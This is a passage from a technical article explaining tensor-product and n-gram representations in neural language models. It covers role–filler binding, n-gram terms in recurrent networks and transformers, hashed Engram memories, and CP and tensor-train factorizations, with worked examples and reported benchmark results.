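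Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound by four properties, such as being a vowel or being formed at the front of the mouth. A Wickelfeature combines one property of a sound with one property each of the sounds before and after it. For example, "came" and "bad" share the Wickelfeature "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant". Listing the properties of the left, middle and right sounds separately would have taken only 33 units per Wickelphone, but adding a second Wickelphone to the same units would have made it impossible to tell which properties belonged together, which is the binding problem again. There are 1,210 possible Wickelfeatures, and the model used 460 of them.

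Smolensky describes the Wickelfeature code as a role–filler sum in which neighbours define the roles, and the designers discarded many of the units. The code also differs from an ordinary sum because each unit is either on or off, so a feature that occurs twice in a word counts only once.

Every input and output unit in the model has a name, so each of the 460 × 460 weights connects two named units. The network learned its 420 training verbs almost perfectly, but the past tense of "come" is still hard to find in the weights because each Wickelphone turns on at least 16 units and each output depends on the weights from all the active units. Rumelhart and McClelland write that the connection strengths for irregular verbs "do not represent these items in any separable way". A one-hot token product is easier to read because only one entry is on at a time.

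### Squaring a role–filler sum

We can also get pairs of tokens by multiplying a role–filler sum by itself. If T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, then

T ⊗ T = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) ⊗ (fⱼ ⊗ rⱼ).

Each term is the tensor product of two tokens that are each bound to a role, such as (dogs ⊗ subject) ⊗ (cats ⊗ object). If words and roles are one-hot vectors, the matching entry is nonzero when "dogs" is the subject and "cats" is the object.

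A linear readout of T ⊗ T can detect equal tokens, though a linear readout of T cannot. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and let T[A, 1] be 1 if A is in position 1 and 0 otherwise. The expression

T[A, 1] × T[A, 2] + T[B, 1] × T[B, 2]

is 1 for AA and BB, and 0 for AB and BA. Each product in it is an entry of T ⊗ T, so the expression is a weighted sum of those entries. It is also the dot product that we get by unbinding both positions and comparing the results.

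We can also recover the token product from the square T ⊗ T. If u₁ and u₂ are the unbinding vectors for the two positions, then (T u₁) ⊗ (T u₂) = x₁ ⊗ x₂, and every entry of this product is a weighted sum of entries of T ⊗ T. The same method recovers the product of n tokens from the tensor product of n copies of T. A network that holds a role–filler sum therefore does not need to store n-gram features separately, because a later layer can multiply entries of the sum to compute the few combinations that a task requires.

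### What changes with learned embeddings

Trained networks use dense embeddings, in which most entries are not zero. With the earlier vectors dogs = (1, 2), chase = (2, 0) and cats = (3, 1), the top left entry of the token product is 3 for both "dogs cats" and "cats dogs", and 2 for "chase dogs". A weight on this entry affects the scores of all these pairs, so it is not specific to any one n-gram.

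If the embeddings are linearly independent, a change of basis restores the earlier one-hot table. It uses dual vectors, as unbinding does, but for the word embeddings. If "dogs" and "cats" are the only words, the dual vectors are (−0.2, 0.6) for "dogs" and (0.4, −0.2) for "cats". Taking dot products with these two vectors turns the embedding of "dogs" into (1, 0) and that of "cats" into (0, 1). Doing this for both indices of a token product gives a one-hot table with an entry for each of the four possible pairs.

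The word "chase" spoils this. Its dot products with the two dual vectors are −0.4 and 0.8, because chase = −0.4 dogs + 0.8 cats. In the new basis, "chase dogs" turns on the entry for "dogs dogs" with a strength of −0.4 and the entry for "cats dogs" with a strength of 0.8. Any linear readout without a constant must therefore satisfy

s(chase dogs) = −0.4 s(dogs dogs) + 0.8 s(cats dogs).

A different basis would not help, since the three vectors are not independent. Four weights now determine the scores of all nine pairs, so we can no longer choose the scores freely. The same problem arises whenever a vocabulary has more words than the embeddings have entries, which is normal for language models. For example, *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (Sun and Lu, 2022) used one vocabulary of 267,735 words with embeddings of 256 entries.

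Dense embeddings also have an advantage. The dot product of two token products is the product of the dot products of their factors:

(a ⊗ b) · (c ⊗ d) = (a · c)(b · d).

Suppose all the vectors have length one, the dot product of "dogs" and "wolves" is 0.8, and the dot product of "chase" and "hunt" is 0.9. The codes for "dogs chase" and "wolves hunt" then have a dot product of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Much of what a readout learns about the first pair will therefore carry over to the second, which is impossible with one-hot vectors.

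We can still score every n-gram when the embeddings are dense. The score for a pair ab is Σ W[i, j] a[i] b[j], which we can tabulate for all pairs. The entries of the network's own vectors do not correspond to individual n-grams, but a researcher with the right formula can calculate what each n-gram contributes.

### N-grams in recurrent networks

Sun and Lu derived such a formula for recurrent networks, where hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) is the hidden vector after token t. When hₜ₋₁ is small, a standard approximation from calculus gives

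hₜ ≈ g(xₜ) + A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁.

Here g(xₜ) = f(xₜ, 0) is the vector the token would produce without any history. The matrix A(xₜ) describes how strongly each entry of the new hidden vector responds to each entry of the old one. For the three words "film not good", applying the formula again to hₜ₋₁, and so on back to the beginning, gives

h ≈ g(good) + A(good) g(not) + A(good) A(not) g(film).

The terms represent "good", "not good" and "film not good". Each is a linear function of a token product, with a vector for the first word and matrices for the later words. But all the terms share the same few hundred entries, so the sum has no separate entry for each n-gram.

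A linear readout of h splits into one score for each n-gram that ends at the current word. Sun and Lu used these scores to study negation in networks trained to classify phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. They collected 73 positive adjectives, such as "enjoyable", and 47 negative ones, such as "tedious", and compared each adjective's score with that of the bigram formed by putting "not" before it. In two common types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, "not" generally reversed the sign of the score. The networks were much worse at learning that "very" strengthens an adjective. Sun and Lu suspect this is because "very" appeared less often in the training data (1,729 times, against 4,601 for "not"). Results improved when they trained models on the average of the vectors at all positions, which exposed more n-grams to the labels.

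They also trained new models that compute only the n-gram terms, using the GRU's formulas for g and A. The table compares these with an ordinary GRU on test data. The first three rows give the percentage of texts classified correctly. The last row gives perplexity, which measures error in predicting the next word, so lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary GRU | All n-gram terms | Longest n-gram only |
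|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review phrases | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| News topics | 91.6 | 91.3 | 84.4 |
| Long film reviews | 87.2 | 89.6 | 50.2 |
| Next-word prediction (perplexity) | 110.1 | 111.1 | 138.8 |

The sum of the n-gram terms does about as well as the full network. The longest term alone is enough for short phrases, but it does no better than guessing on long reviews, so the shorter n-grams matter.

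These results show that n-gram terms are sufficient for the tasks, but not that an ordinary GRU relies on them, since Sun and Lu trained the two kinds of model separately. They tested the approximation more directly by using the formula to predict a network's next hidden vector from its actual previous one. The average error was 15 to 22 per cent of the vector's length for the GRU and 33 to 47 per cent for the LSTM, depending on how strongly training penalized large weights. These errors are for a single step, and Sun and Lu warn that they can accumulate. The n-gram scores therefore roughly describe what a recurrent network computes.

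### N-grams in transformers

Attention multiplies vectors from two positions without approximation. An attention head, one of several parallel units, computes the score xₜᵀ M xᵢ to determine how much position t draws on position i, where M is a matrix of learned weights. This score is a weighted sum of products of an entry of xₜ with an entry of xᵢ, so it is a linear readout of xₜ ⊗ xᵢ. If the two vectors are role–filler sums, the score is a weighted sum over pairs of bound tokens, as in the squared role–filler sum.

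Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used this fact to extract rules from GPT-2 small. They began with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. If feature j has direction dⱼ and strength fⱼ(x) in the vector x, the attention score becomes

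Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) (dⱼᵀ M dₖ).

The number in the last brackets is the weight for one pair of features. The feature strengths serve the same purpose as one-hot vectors, since most are zero and each may be interpretable. In the first layer, features correspond to tokens, so a pair of features can be written as a skip-gram such as "If … then", which is two tokens with a gap of any length between them.

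Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each attention head and tried to predict from such patterns whether a feature would be active. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all. It did not cover weaker activations, which could follow other rules.

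A list of pairs also leaves out the competition between tokens. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all positions, so one token can draw attention away from another. One feature was active at the end of web addresses, but less so if "twitter" appeared earlier in the text. Friedman and colleagues found such absence rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. They tested the effect by putting one to four copies of the distracting word in front of a text, and the feature's activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few features that depended on how often a word occurred. People usually interpret features by looking at texts that activate them, so they would easily miss a rule that requires a word to be absent.

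Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extracted n-gram tables from the weights of larger models without running them on any text. For the simplest table, they send each token's embedding to the unembedding, skipping all the layers, and record the scores for the next token. Other tables include one layer's contribution. One attention head in the model OLMo-7B, for instance, favoured "purposes" after "for use". When the researchers removed this head, the score fell as expected, but only by 0.0019, perhaps because other parts of the model do the same thing.

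Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained further to make it less harmful. On a standard test of toxic output, the original scored 21.25 and the chat version 0. But the total probability that the extracted bigram tables assigned to a list of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Strongly provocative prompts still produced toxic text from the chat version 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the original. In this case the bigram table was a better guide to the remaining toxicity than the standard test. Chen and colleagues caution that their expansion leaves a remainder that need not be small, and they studied only two- and three-token patterns.

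There is stronger evidence that language models use the simplest n-grams. In models with up to a billion parameters, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. These sets can contain less than 0.2 per cent of a model's parameters, but they are critical to its performance.

It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour longer n-grams explain. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites Nguyen's finding that rules built from n-grams in the training data could match a model's top prediction up to 68 to 79 per cent of the time. The procedure looks for the best rule separately for each prediction, so a single fixed n-gram table would probably do worse.

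Designers can also supply the n-grams. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a language model with a fixed table that lists, for each stored n-gram, the tokens that most often follow it. The model looks up the longest matches for the current text and combines the embeddings of the listed tokens into an additional input vector. The table is readable, but the input vector is dense, and the table does not determine how later layers use that vector.

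## Growth in dimension and ways to contain it

A table with one readable weight for every n-gram is practical only if the n-grams are very short or the vocabulary is very small. With one-hot vectors and a vocabulary of V tokens, the token product of n tokens has Vⁿ entries. For V = 50,000 and n = 3, that is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 250 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Dense embeddings with d entries reduce the count to dⁿ, but each additional token still multiplies it by d.

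The role–filler sum is much smaller. Its size is the number of entries in a filler vector times the number in a role vector. Exact unbinding needs role vectors with at least as many entries as there are roles, so the size grows only in proportion to the number of positions.

| Code | Number of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token product, one-hot | Vⁿ | 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Token product, dense | dⁿ | 64⁵ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹ |
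| Role–filler sum | filler entries × role entries | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
| Square of that sum | (filler entries × role entries)² | 4,096² ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Role–filler sum for trees up to depth D | d(2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1) | 64 × 2,047 = 131,008 for D = 10 |

Recursive roles bring exponential growth back, as the last row shows. Each level of branching doubles the number of role entries, so words at depth k need a block of d × 2ᵏ entries, and the formula adds up the blocks from depth 0 to depth D. At depth 20 the total is 134 million entries. Smolensky's alternative gives every path an independent role vector, and it grows at the same rate because the number of paths does. A sentence of 20 words uses only 20 of the two million paths that a tree of depth 20 allows.

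Most n-grams likewise never occur. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained language models on 262 billion tokens with a vocabulary of about 128,000. Even if every trigram in that text were different, it would contain only about one in 8,000 of the possible trigrams. In practice, a few n-grams recur often. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, counted n-grams in 95 million tokens of web text and found that the 100,000 most frequent bigrams made up about 55 per cent of all bigram occurrences, while the same number of trigrams made up about 23 per cent of trigram occurrences. A full table would therefore consist almost entirely of weights that no training text could determine.

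### Folding the table into one vector

In the 1990s, Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, in which the code for a whole structure is no longer than the code for one word. They bind a filler f to a role r by circular convolution:

(f ⊛ r)ₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ rₖ₋ⱼ,

where an index that runs off one end of the vector continues at the other. For vectors with entries numbered 0, 1 and 2, the result is

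- entry 0: f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁
- entry 1: f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂
- entry 2: f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀.

Each of the nine entries of the table f ⊗ r appears here exactly once. Circular convolution is therefore a fixed linear map of the tensor product, and a holographic code has the form W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ), where W contains only zeros and ones. Since the map is linear, the earlier proof still applies, and no linear readout can detect whether two positions hold the same token.

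Unbinding usually multiplies the code t by the role again, with the indices running the other way, so entry k of the result is Σⱼ rⱼ tⱼ₊ₖ. For example, the filler (1, 2, 0) and the role (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, have the convolution (0.6, 2, 1.6). Unbinding it gives (1.96, 2.48, 1.44), which is the filler plus 0.48 times each of its shifted copies, (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1). The full table f ⊗ r would have returned (1, 2, 0) exactly. So the compression adds noise even when the code holds only one pair, and crosstalk between pairs adds more.

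Longer vectors make the noise easier to remove. Suppose that all vectors have N random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/N, which gives them a length of about one. Unbinding then returns the correct filler plus an error of about the same length, and every further pair in the code adds another such error. But these errors point in random directions. With N = 1,000 and five pairs, the result has a dot product of about 1 with the correct word and typically about ±0.08 with a wrong one. Even the best match among 50,000 wrong words would reach only about 0.3, so a search for the nearest word succeeds. The vector has 1,000 entries, while the full table would have a million.

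However, inspection now depends on having the list of words and their filler vectors. In this example, noise accounts for about five-sixths of the squared length of the unbound vector, so that vector alone is a poor estimate of any filler vector.

Convolution also ignores the order of its factors. This does no harm when one factor is a filler and the other a role, but a compressed product of tokens would be useless for encoding word order, because dogs ⊛ cats equals cats ⊛ dogs. The same problem arises in trees. The code for any path is as short as a word vector, but left ⊛ right equals right ⊛ left, so the left branch of a right branch has the same role as the right branch of a left branch. A common remedy is to rearrange the entries of one factor in a fixed way before each convolution.

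### Hashed n-gram tables

If we circularly convolve two one-hot vectors of length N, with their ones at places i and j, the result has a single 1 at place i + j, or at i + j − N if i + j is past the last place. This is a simple hash function, a fixed rule that turns an n-gram into a row number. Bigrams with the same row number collide, so a bigram always collides with its reverse, because i + j is the same in either order. A better rule would separate those two, but no rule can give 16 billion possible bigrams separate rows in a table with a few million.

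Engram, a memory that Cheng and colleagues developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses hashing to add n-gram vectors to a transformer. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which reduces the vocabulary by 23 per cent. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. In the main models, eight hash functions map each of these n-grams to one row in each of eight tables. Engram then joins the 16 rows into one memory vector e.

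In terms of the token product, each table computes

E H (x₁ ⊗ … ⊗ xₙ).

The x's are one-hot vectors, H sums all entries that share a row number, and E holds the learned row vectors. In practice, the program never builds the product because it can calculate the row number directly from the tokens.

A gate decides how much of the memory vector enters the residual stream. It compares e with the current hidden vector h:

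α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d).

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, W_K is a learned matrix, and σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies a second projection of e by α, passes the result through a small filter over neighbouring positions, and adds the output to the stream.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that had a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram memory with one that used the same number of parameters for additional "experts", blocks of which each token uses only a few. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total. The Engram model scored 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the other model, and 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9. When they switched the memory off after training, performance on factual questions fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of its former level, while reading comprehension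 kept 81 to 93 per cent. Part of the loss may have occurred because the model had never trained without its memory. Still, the difference between the tasks is good evidence that the model used the memory for facts.

### What a collision does to readability

Engram's row numbers are easy to inspect, because anyone with the hash functions can calculate which rows an n-gram uses. The contents are harder to interpret, because different n-grams can share a row. Suppose that "New York" and "dogs chase" share one, that the ideal vector for the first is (1, 0) and for the second (0, 1), and that "New York" occurs nine times as often. Training that minimized squared error would set the row to (0.9, 0.1). A person reading that row would see little besides "New York", and changing it to suit "dogs chase" would also change the vector used for "New York".

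Several tables help the model separate the two, since n-grams that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in all eight. But neither n-gram has a row of its own. Each n-gram's vector consists of eight pieces, each shared with a different set of other n-grams. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 500,000 rows, the table size in Lin's main experiment, each row has about 33,000 possible bigrams, though most of them never occur.

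The number of collisions also depends on the details of the hash. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports unusually many bigram collisions when the table size is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. This can happen with a simple hash that assigns the bigram of tokens a and b to row aV + b modulo the table size, where V is the vocabulary size. If the table has exactly 30V rows, all bigrams that end in "the" share 30 rows, however many different words come before it.

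It is less clear how much collisions hurt prediction. *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training* (2026) found that enlarging a table from 60,000 to 1.52 million entries improved performance, and attributes this to fewer collisions. But a larger table also has more parameters. Lin kept the number of parameters fixed and gave each of the 100,000 most frequent bigrams and trigrams its own row. The average loss was 4.4799, compared with 4.4809 for ordinary hashing, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Lin suggests that collisions may even help by preventing overfitting. The experiment used only about 82 million training tokens, so the result might not hold for large models. It is still encouraging for inspection, because giving the most frequent n-grams their own rows did not measurably hurt prediction, although the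 model ran 11 to 12 per cent slower.

The gates are a less reliable guide than they appear. Cheng and colleagues show them opening at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", but each token has eight gates, and they displayed the ones that best matched such patterns. In one of Lin's models, tokens with gates above 0.8 had an average loss of 5.28, while those with gates between 0.2 and 0.4 had a loss of 3.90. An open gate is therefore not a sign of a good prediction, though the memory may still have helped where the gates were open, since those tokens may have been harder to predict anyway.

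Training can also leave a model making almost no use of its table. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, the larger with a table of 1.77 billion parameters, in which training closed the gates almost completely, so that removing the memory barely hurt performance. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and the noisy lookup did more harm than good. Reading the rows of such a table would not show how the model works.

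Where a model does use its table, the fixed row numbers allow precise changes. *User as Engram* (2026) writes facts about individual users into the rows for chosen n-grams. Each change affects the model only at positions that use those rows, including positions where a different n-gram has the same row number.

*Lngram v2* (2026) avoids hashing by replacing tokens with symbols from a latent set of size K, so a table with Kⁿ rows can give every sequence of n symbols its own row. With 16 symbols and n = 3, the table has 4,096 rows. No two symbol sequences collide, but interpreting a row requires finding out what its symbols stand for.

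### Factorizing the weights

A single token product has rank one, so we can store it as a list of its token vectors and don't need to compress it. Factorization instead reduces the size of the large weight tensor that a readout applies to the product.

The canonical polyadic form, or CP form, writes the weight tensor as a sum of R simple products. For trigrams,

𝒲 = Σᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ.

The score of a context x ⊗ y ⊗ z is its dot product with 𝒲. Since the dot product of two token products is the product of the dot products of their factors,

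s(x, y, z) = Σᵣ (aᵣ · x)(bᵣ · y)(cᵣ · z).

With one-hot tokens, each dot product just looks up a number. We look up R numbers for each of the three tokens, multiply them in threes, one from each token, and add the R products, without building a tensor of order three.

For example, let the readout give 1 to trigrams that alternate between "chase" and a noun, such as "dogs chase cats" or "chase dogs chase", and 0 to all others. With the vocabulary in the order dogs, chase, cats, let N = (1, 0, 1) mark the nouns and C = (0, 1, 0) mark "chase". The 27 weights are then

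N ⊗ C ⊗ N + C ⊗ N ⊗ C.

"Dogs chase cats" scores 1 × 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 × 0 = 1, and "dogs cats chase" scores 1 × 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. The components are also easy to read, since one stands for noun–chase–noun and the other for chase–noun–chase.

A tensor train replaces the separate components with a chain of small matrices. The first token selects a row vector v(x), the middle token a matrix M(y), and the last token a column vector w(z). Their product is the score:

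s(x, y, z) = v(x) M(y) w(z).

To score the same trigrams, let v be (1, 0) for a noun and (0, 1) for "chase", and let w be (0, 1) for a noun and (1, 0) for "chase". The matrix for "chase" has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the matrix for a noun has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). For "dogs chase cats", the vector starts as (1, 0), becomes (0, 1) after "chase", and gives a score of 1 when combined with w for "cats". For "dogs cats chase", the second noun turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so the score is 0. As long as nouns and "chase" alternate, the vector shows which came last.

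Each additional token of context needs one more matrix. The CP form is the special case in which all the middle matrices are diagonal, so the R components never mix. It therefore has far fewer parameters for the same R, for example with trigrams, a vocabulary of 50,000 and R = 100.

| Form | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight tensor | V³ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tensor train | 2VR + VR² | 5.1 × 10⁸ |
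| CP | 3VR | 1.5 × 10⁷ |

Factorization can also improve predictions for rare combinations, since n-grams with a token in common share parameters. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Lexical Features via Low-Rank Tensors*, tested this on language tasks that relied on hand-designed features, such as a word paired with a grammatical property. They treated each feature as a tensor product of one-hot vectors and factorized the weights. Besides CP, they used the Tucker form, which maps each word to r numbers and then applies a full weight tensor, called the core, to them. For n words the core has about rⁿ entries, so it still grows exponentially, while CP grows in proportion to n.

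One task was to decide which earlier word a phrase such as "with a telescope" modifies. A combination of the Tucker and CP forms was right 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent for the best earlier system that used the same resources. On a task of identifying relations between people, places and organizations, the better form depended on the amount of training data. With all 43,518 training examples, the best Tucker model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 57.0, compared with 55.5 for CP. With only 10,000, CP led by 48.6 to 47.8. Yu and colleagues attribute CP's advantage on small data sets to its having fewer parameters to estimate.

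### Which factors have a definite meaning

In the example, the vector in the tensor train had one entry for nouns and one for "chase". But another train gives the same scores with different numbers. Choose any invertible matrices P and Q. Then

v(x) M(y) w(z) = [v(x)P] [P⁻¹M(y)Q] [Q⁻¹w(z)],

because PP⁻¹ and QQ⁻¹ cancel. The three brackets are the parts of a new tensor train.

For instance, let P and Q both have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The starting vector for a noun changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), while that for "chase" remains (0, 1). The second entry is now 1 for every word, so it no longer marks "chase". The matrix for a noun now has the rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and is no longer recognizable as "expects a verb before it". All 27 scores stay the same, so we could not determine which train is right by experimenting on the outputs.

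Other properties of a tensor train do not depend on the choice of P. If two beginnings of a text lead to the same vector for one P, they do so for every P, and the model gives both the same score when the same continuation follows. A researcher can therefore compare contexts, but should not assign a meaning to a single entry. A convention can remove most of the freedom in choosing P, for example by requiring perpendicular components in order of size, as in the singular value decomposition. The numbers are then definite, but they need not correspond to nouns and verbs.

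CP factors are more definite. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, give a condition due to Kruskal under which an exact CP form is unique, apart from the order of the components and the scaling of their factors. Put the R vectors for each position side by side as the columns of a matrix. The k-rank of this matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. For trigrams, the factors are unique if

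k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2R + 2.

In the example, R is 2 and the columns for each position are N and C in some order. N and C are independent, so each k-rank is 2, and the condition holds with 6 on both sides. No other pair of simple products gives the same 27 weights. Here a researcher who knew only the scores could recover "noun–chase–noun" and "chase–noun–chase" as the components.

Bigrams do not have this advantage. The table N ⊗ C + C ⊗ N also equals

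½ (N + C) ⊗ (N + C) − ½ (N − C) ⊗ (N − C),

whose components are not readable as patterns of words. The same ambiguity appears in longer n-grams if two components have the same factor in one position. The sum a ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c₁ + a ⊗ b₂ ⊗ c₂ is a times a table of rank two, and we can split that table in many ways.

Tarasov and colleagues explain that finding the smallest possible R is NP-hard, and that some tensors have no best approximation with a given R. Fitting methods also become numerically unstable when the order is high. Kruskal's condition applies to exact representations, so it does not guarantee that two approximate fits to a trained network will agree.

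### Two tensor language models

Before the recent interest in n-gram memories, researchers had used tensor trains to build whole language models. The Tensor Space Language Model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, starts from their readable n-gram tensor but uses dense embeddings and a chain of factors. Scoring a text then takes one step per token:

hₜ = (W hₜ₋₁) ⊙ (U xₜ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is almost a recurrent network. The usual kind adds the two vectors and applies a nonlinear function, while this model multiplies them.

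On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the model had 256 hidden units and processed sequences of 30 tokens. A full weight tensor for such sequences would have 256³⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷² entries, whereas W and U together have 131,072. The model reached a test perplexity of 108.1. Zhang and colleagues measured 110.3 for an LSTM of the same size and 124.1 for an ordinary recurrent network, and cite 141.2 for a classical five-gram model. Larger LSTMs had already reached about 81, so the experiment showed that the method worked, but not that it was the best available.

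Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling Using Tensor Trains*, made the connection to recurrent networks more general. In their Tensor Train Language Model, every token has its own R × R matrix, and each step multiplies the hidden vector by the matrix for the new token. The number of hidden units is the R of the tensor train. They show that three earlier recurrent networks are special cases, in the sense that each results from a certain choice of matrices:

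- Second-order networks use a complete table of weights for products of an input entry and a hidden entry, followed by a nonlinear function.
- Recurrent arithmetic circuits use the entry-by-entry product above, with no nonlinear function.
- Multiplicative-integration networks use the same product and then apply a nonlinear function.

Only the arithmetic circuits are strictly tensor trains. With a nonlinear function between the steps, the final score is no longer a linear readout of the token product. Su and colleagues found that adding such a function made their own variants worse but had little effect on the lowest perplexity of the other networks. They warn against applying conclusions about tensor trains directly to nonlinear networks.

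The table shows test perplexities for models with 20 hidden units. In the "Tiny" and "Large" variants, Su and colleagues built the token matrices from smaller parts.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tensor train | 559.8 | 546.4 |
| Multiplicative-integration network | 119.1 | 99.6 |
| Recurrent arithmetic circuit | 116.8 | 97.6 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 115.3 | 96.6 |
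| Second-order network | 108.2 | 96.0 |
| Tiny variant | 106.8 | 94.9 |
| Large variant | 99.3 | 82.3 |

The plain tensor train did far worse than the other models, despite having slightly more parameters. The two variants beat the ordinary network at this size but lost that advantage at larger sizes. The Large variant began to overfit at about 25 hidden units, while the ordinary network was still improving at 40.

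A strict tensor train is still unusually easy to inspect. The effect of the phrase "not very good" on its hidden vector is exactly the product of three matrices, whereas Sun and Lu could only approximate an n-gram's contribution to a recurrent network. Changing the arbitrary choice of P changes the entries of that product but not its effect on the scores.

### Sharing factors between n-gram lengths

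In Engram, "York City" and "New York City" have unrelated rows in separate tables, although one phrase contains the other. Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Tensorizing Engram*, replaced the hash tables with a CP form called TN-gram, which builds both vectors from the same factors. For n-grams of up to three tokens, the vectors are

- "New York City": A₁[New] ⊙ A₂[York] ⊙ A₃[City]
- "York City": w₁ ⊙ A₂[York] ⊙ A₃[City].

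A₁, A₂ and A₃ are tables, one for each position, with a row of R numbers for each token. The learned vector w₁ fills the place of the missing token, much as a vector of ones did in the n-gram tensor of Zhang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the columns of A₁ are independent, the vector for "York City" is a weighted sum of the vectors for all the trigrams that end in it.

No two n-grams share a row, so there are no hash collisions. An n-gram that never occurred in training still gets a meaningful vector if its tokens occurred in the same positions in other n-grams. The tables A need only nVR parameters, whereas a complete table of bigram embeddings for 30,000 tokens and 4,096-entry vectors would need 3.69 trillion.

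Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers of 9 and 18 layers with n-grams of up to five tokens. Bits per byte measure the error in predicting text, so lower is better. The task score combines accuracy on a range of other tests.

| Layers | Memory | Added parameters | Bits per byte | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | – | 1.251 | 0.060 |
| 9 | Engram | 26 million | 1.209 | 0.072 |
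| 9 | TN-gram | 19 million | 1.208 | 0.083 |
| 18 | None | – | 1.086 | 0.107 |
| 18 | Engram | 60 million | 1.070 | 0.115 |
| 18 | TN-gram | 48 million | 1.071 | 0.120 |

TN-gram predicted text about as well as Engram with 20 to 27 per cent fewer added parameters. With bigrams alone it did slightly worse, which makes sense because there were no shorter n-grams to share factors with. Extending the n-grams to five tokens gave most of the benefit of greater length. Raising R consistently reduced the error, while giving Engram more hash functions helped only a little.

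These models used a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and TN-gram kept a small lead in one further test with 8,192. Engram's experiments used about 128,000. At that size, TN-gram tables with R = 1,024 for five positions would have about 655 million parameters, which is feasible, but we can't tell from the small experiments whether so few components would be enough. TN-gram also needs more computation than a lookup, and Zhou and colleagues had not yet optimized its speed.

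TN-gram replaces rows whose n-grams are unclear with components built from known token values. To interpret component r, we can list the tokens with the largest numbers in column r of each table, and so find patterns like noun–chase–noun if the model has learned any. But the numbers can be negative, so two unusual tokens may activate a component when their negative values multiply to a positive one. The model also rescales each n-gram's vector to a standard size, so the strength of one component depends on all the others. Kruskal's condition applies to the factors only before this rescaling. Zhou and colleagues evaluated TN-gram on its predictions and size, so it remains an open question whether people would recognize the patterns in its columns.

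## What low-rank truncation keeps and discards

TN-gram fixes the number of components before training. We can also decompose a complete table and discard the small components. For a table with two indices, one way of doing this gives the best approximation of the table as a whole, but that approximation can be poor for individual words.

### The best approximation of a matrix

According to the Eckart–Young theorem, the r largest components of a matrix's singular value decomposition add up to a best approximation of rank r. Error is usually measured as the sum of the squared errors of all entries, which after truncation equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …. The theorem also holds for any other measure that stays the same when we rotate the rows or columns.

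The earlier code for "dogs chase cats" is a role–filler sum with rows (3, 5, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and its singular values are 6.91 and 1.14. Keeping only the larger component gives the rows (3.30, 4.80, 3.00) and (1.11, 1.61, 1.01), which preserves 97 per cent of the sum of the squared entries. Unbinding the truncated table gives the following.

| Role | Original filler | After truncation | Nearest word |
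|---|---|---|---|
| subject | dogs (1, 2) | (1.50, 0.50) | chase |
| verb | chase (2, 0) | (1.80, 0.60) | chase |
| object | cats (3, 1) | (3.00, 1.01) | cats |

The sentence now reads "chase chase cats". In a table of rank one, every filler is a multiple of the same vector, so the words' vectors differ only in length. Truncation distorts "dogs" most because its vector points furthest from the common direction. The discarded 3 per cent of the squared size contained most of what distinguished the subject from the verb.

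### Three or more positions

The weights that score trigrams in a token product form a tensor with three indices, and the theorem has no equally clean counterpart for such tensors. De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that a best approximation of a given rank may not exist.

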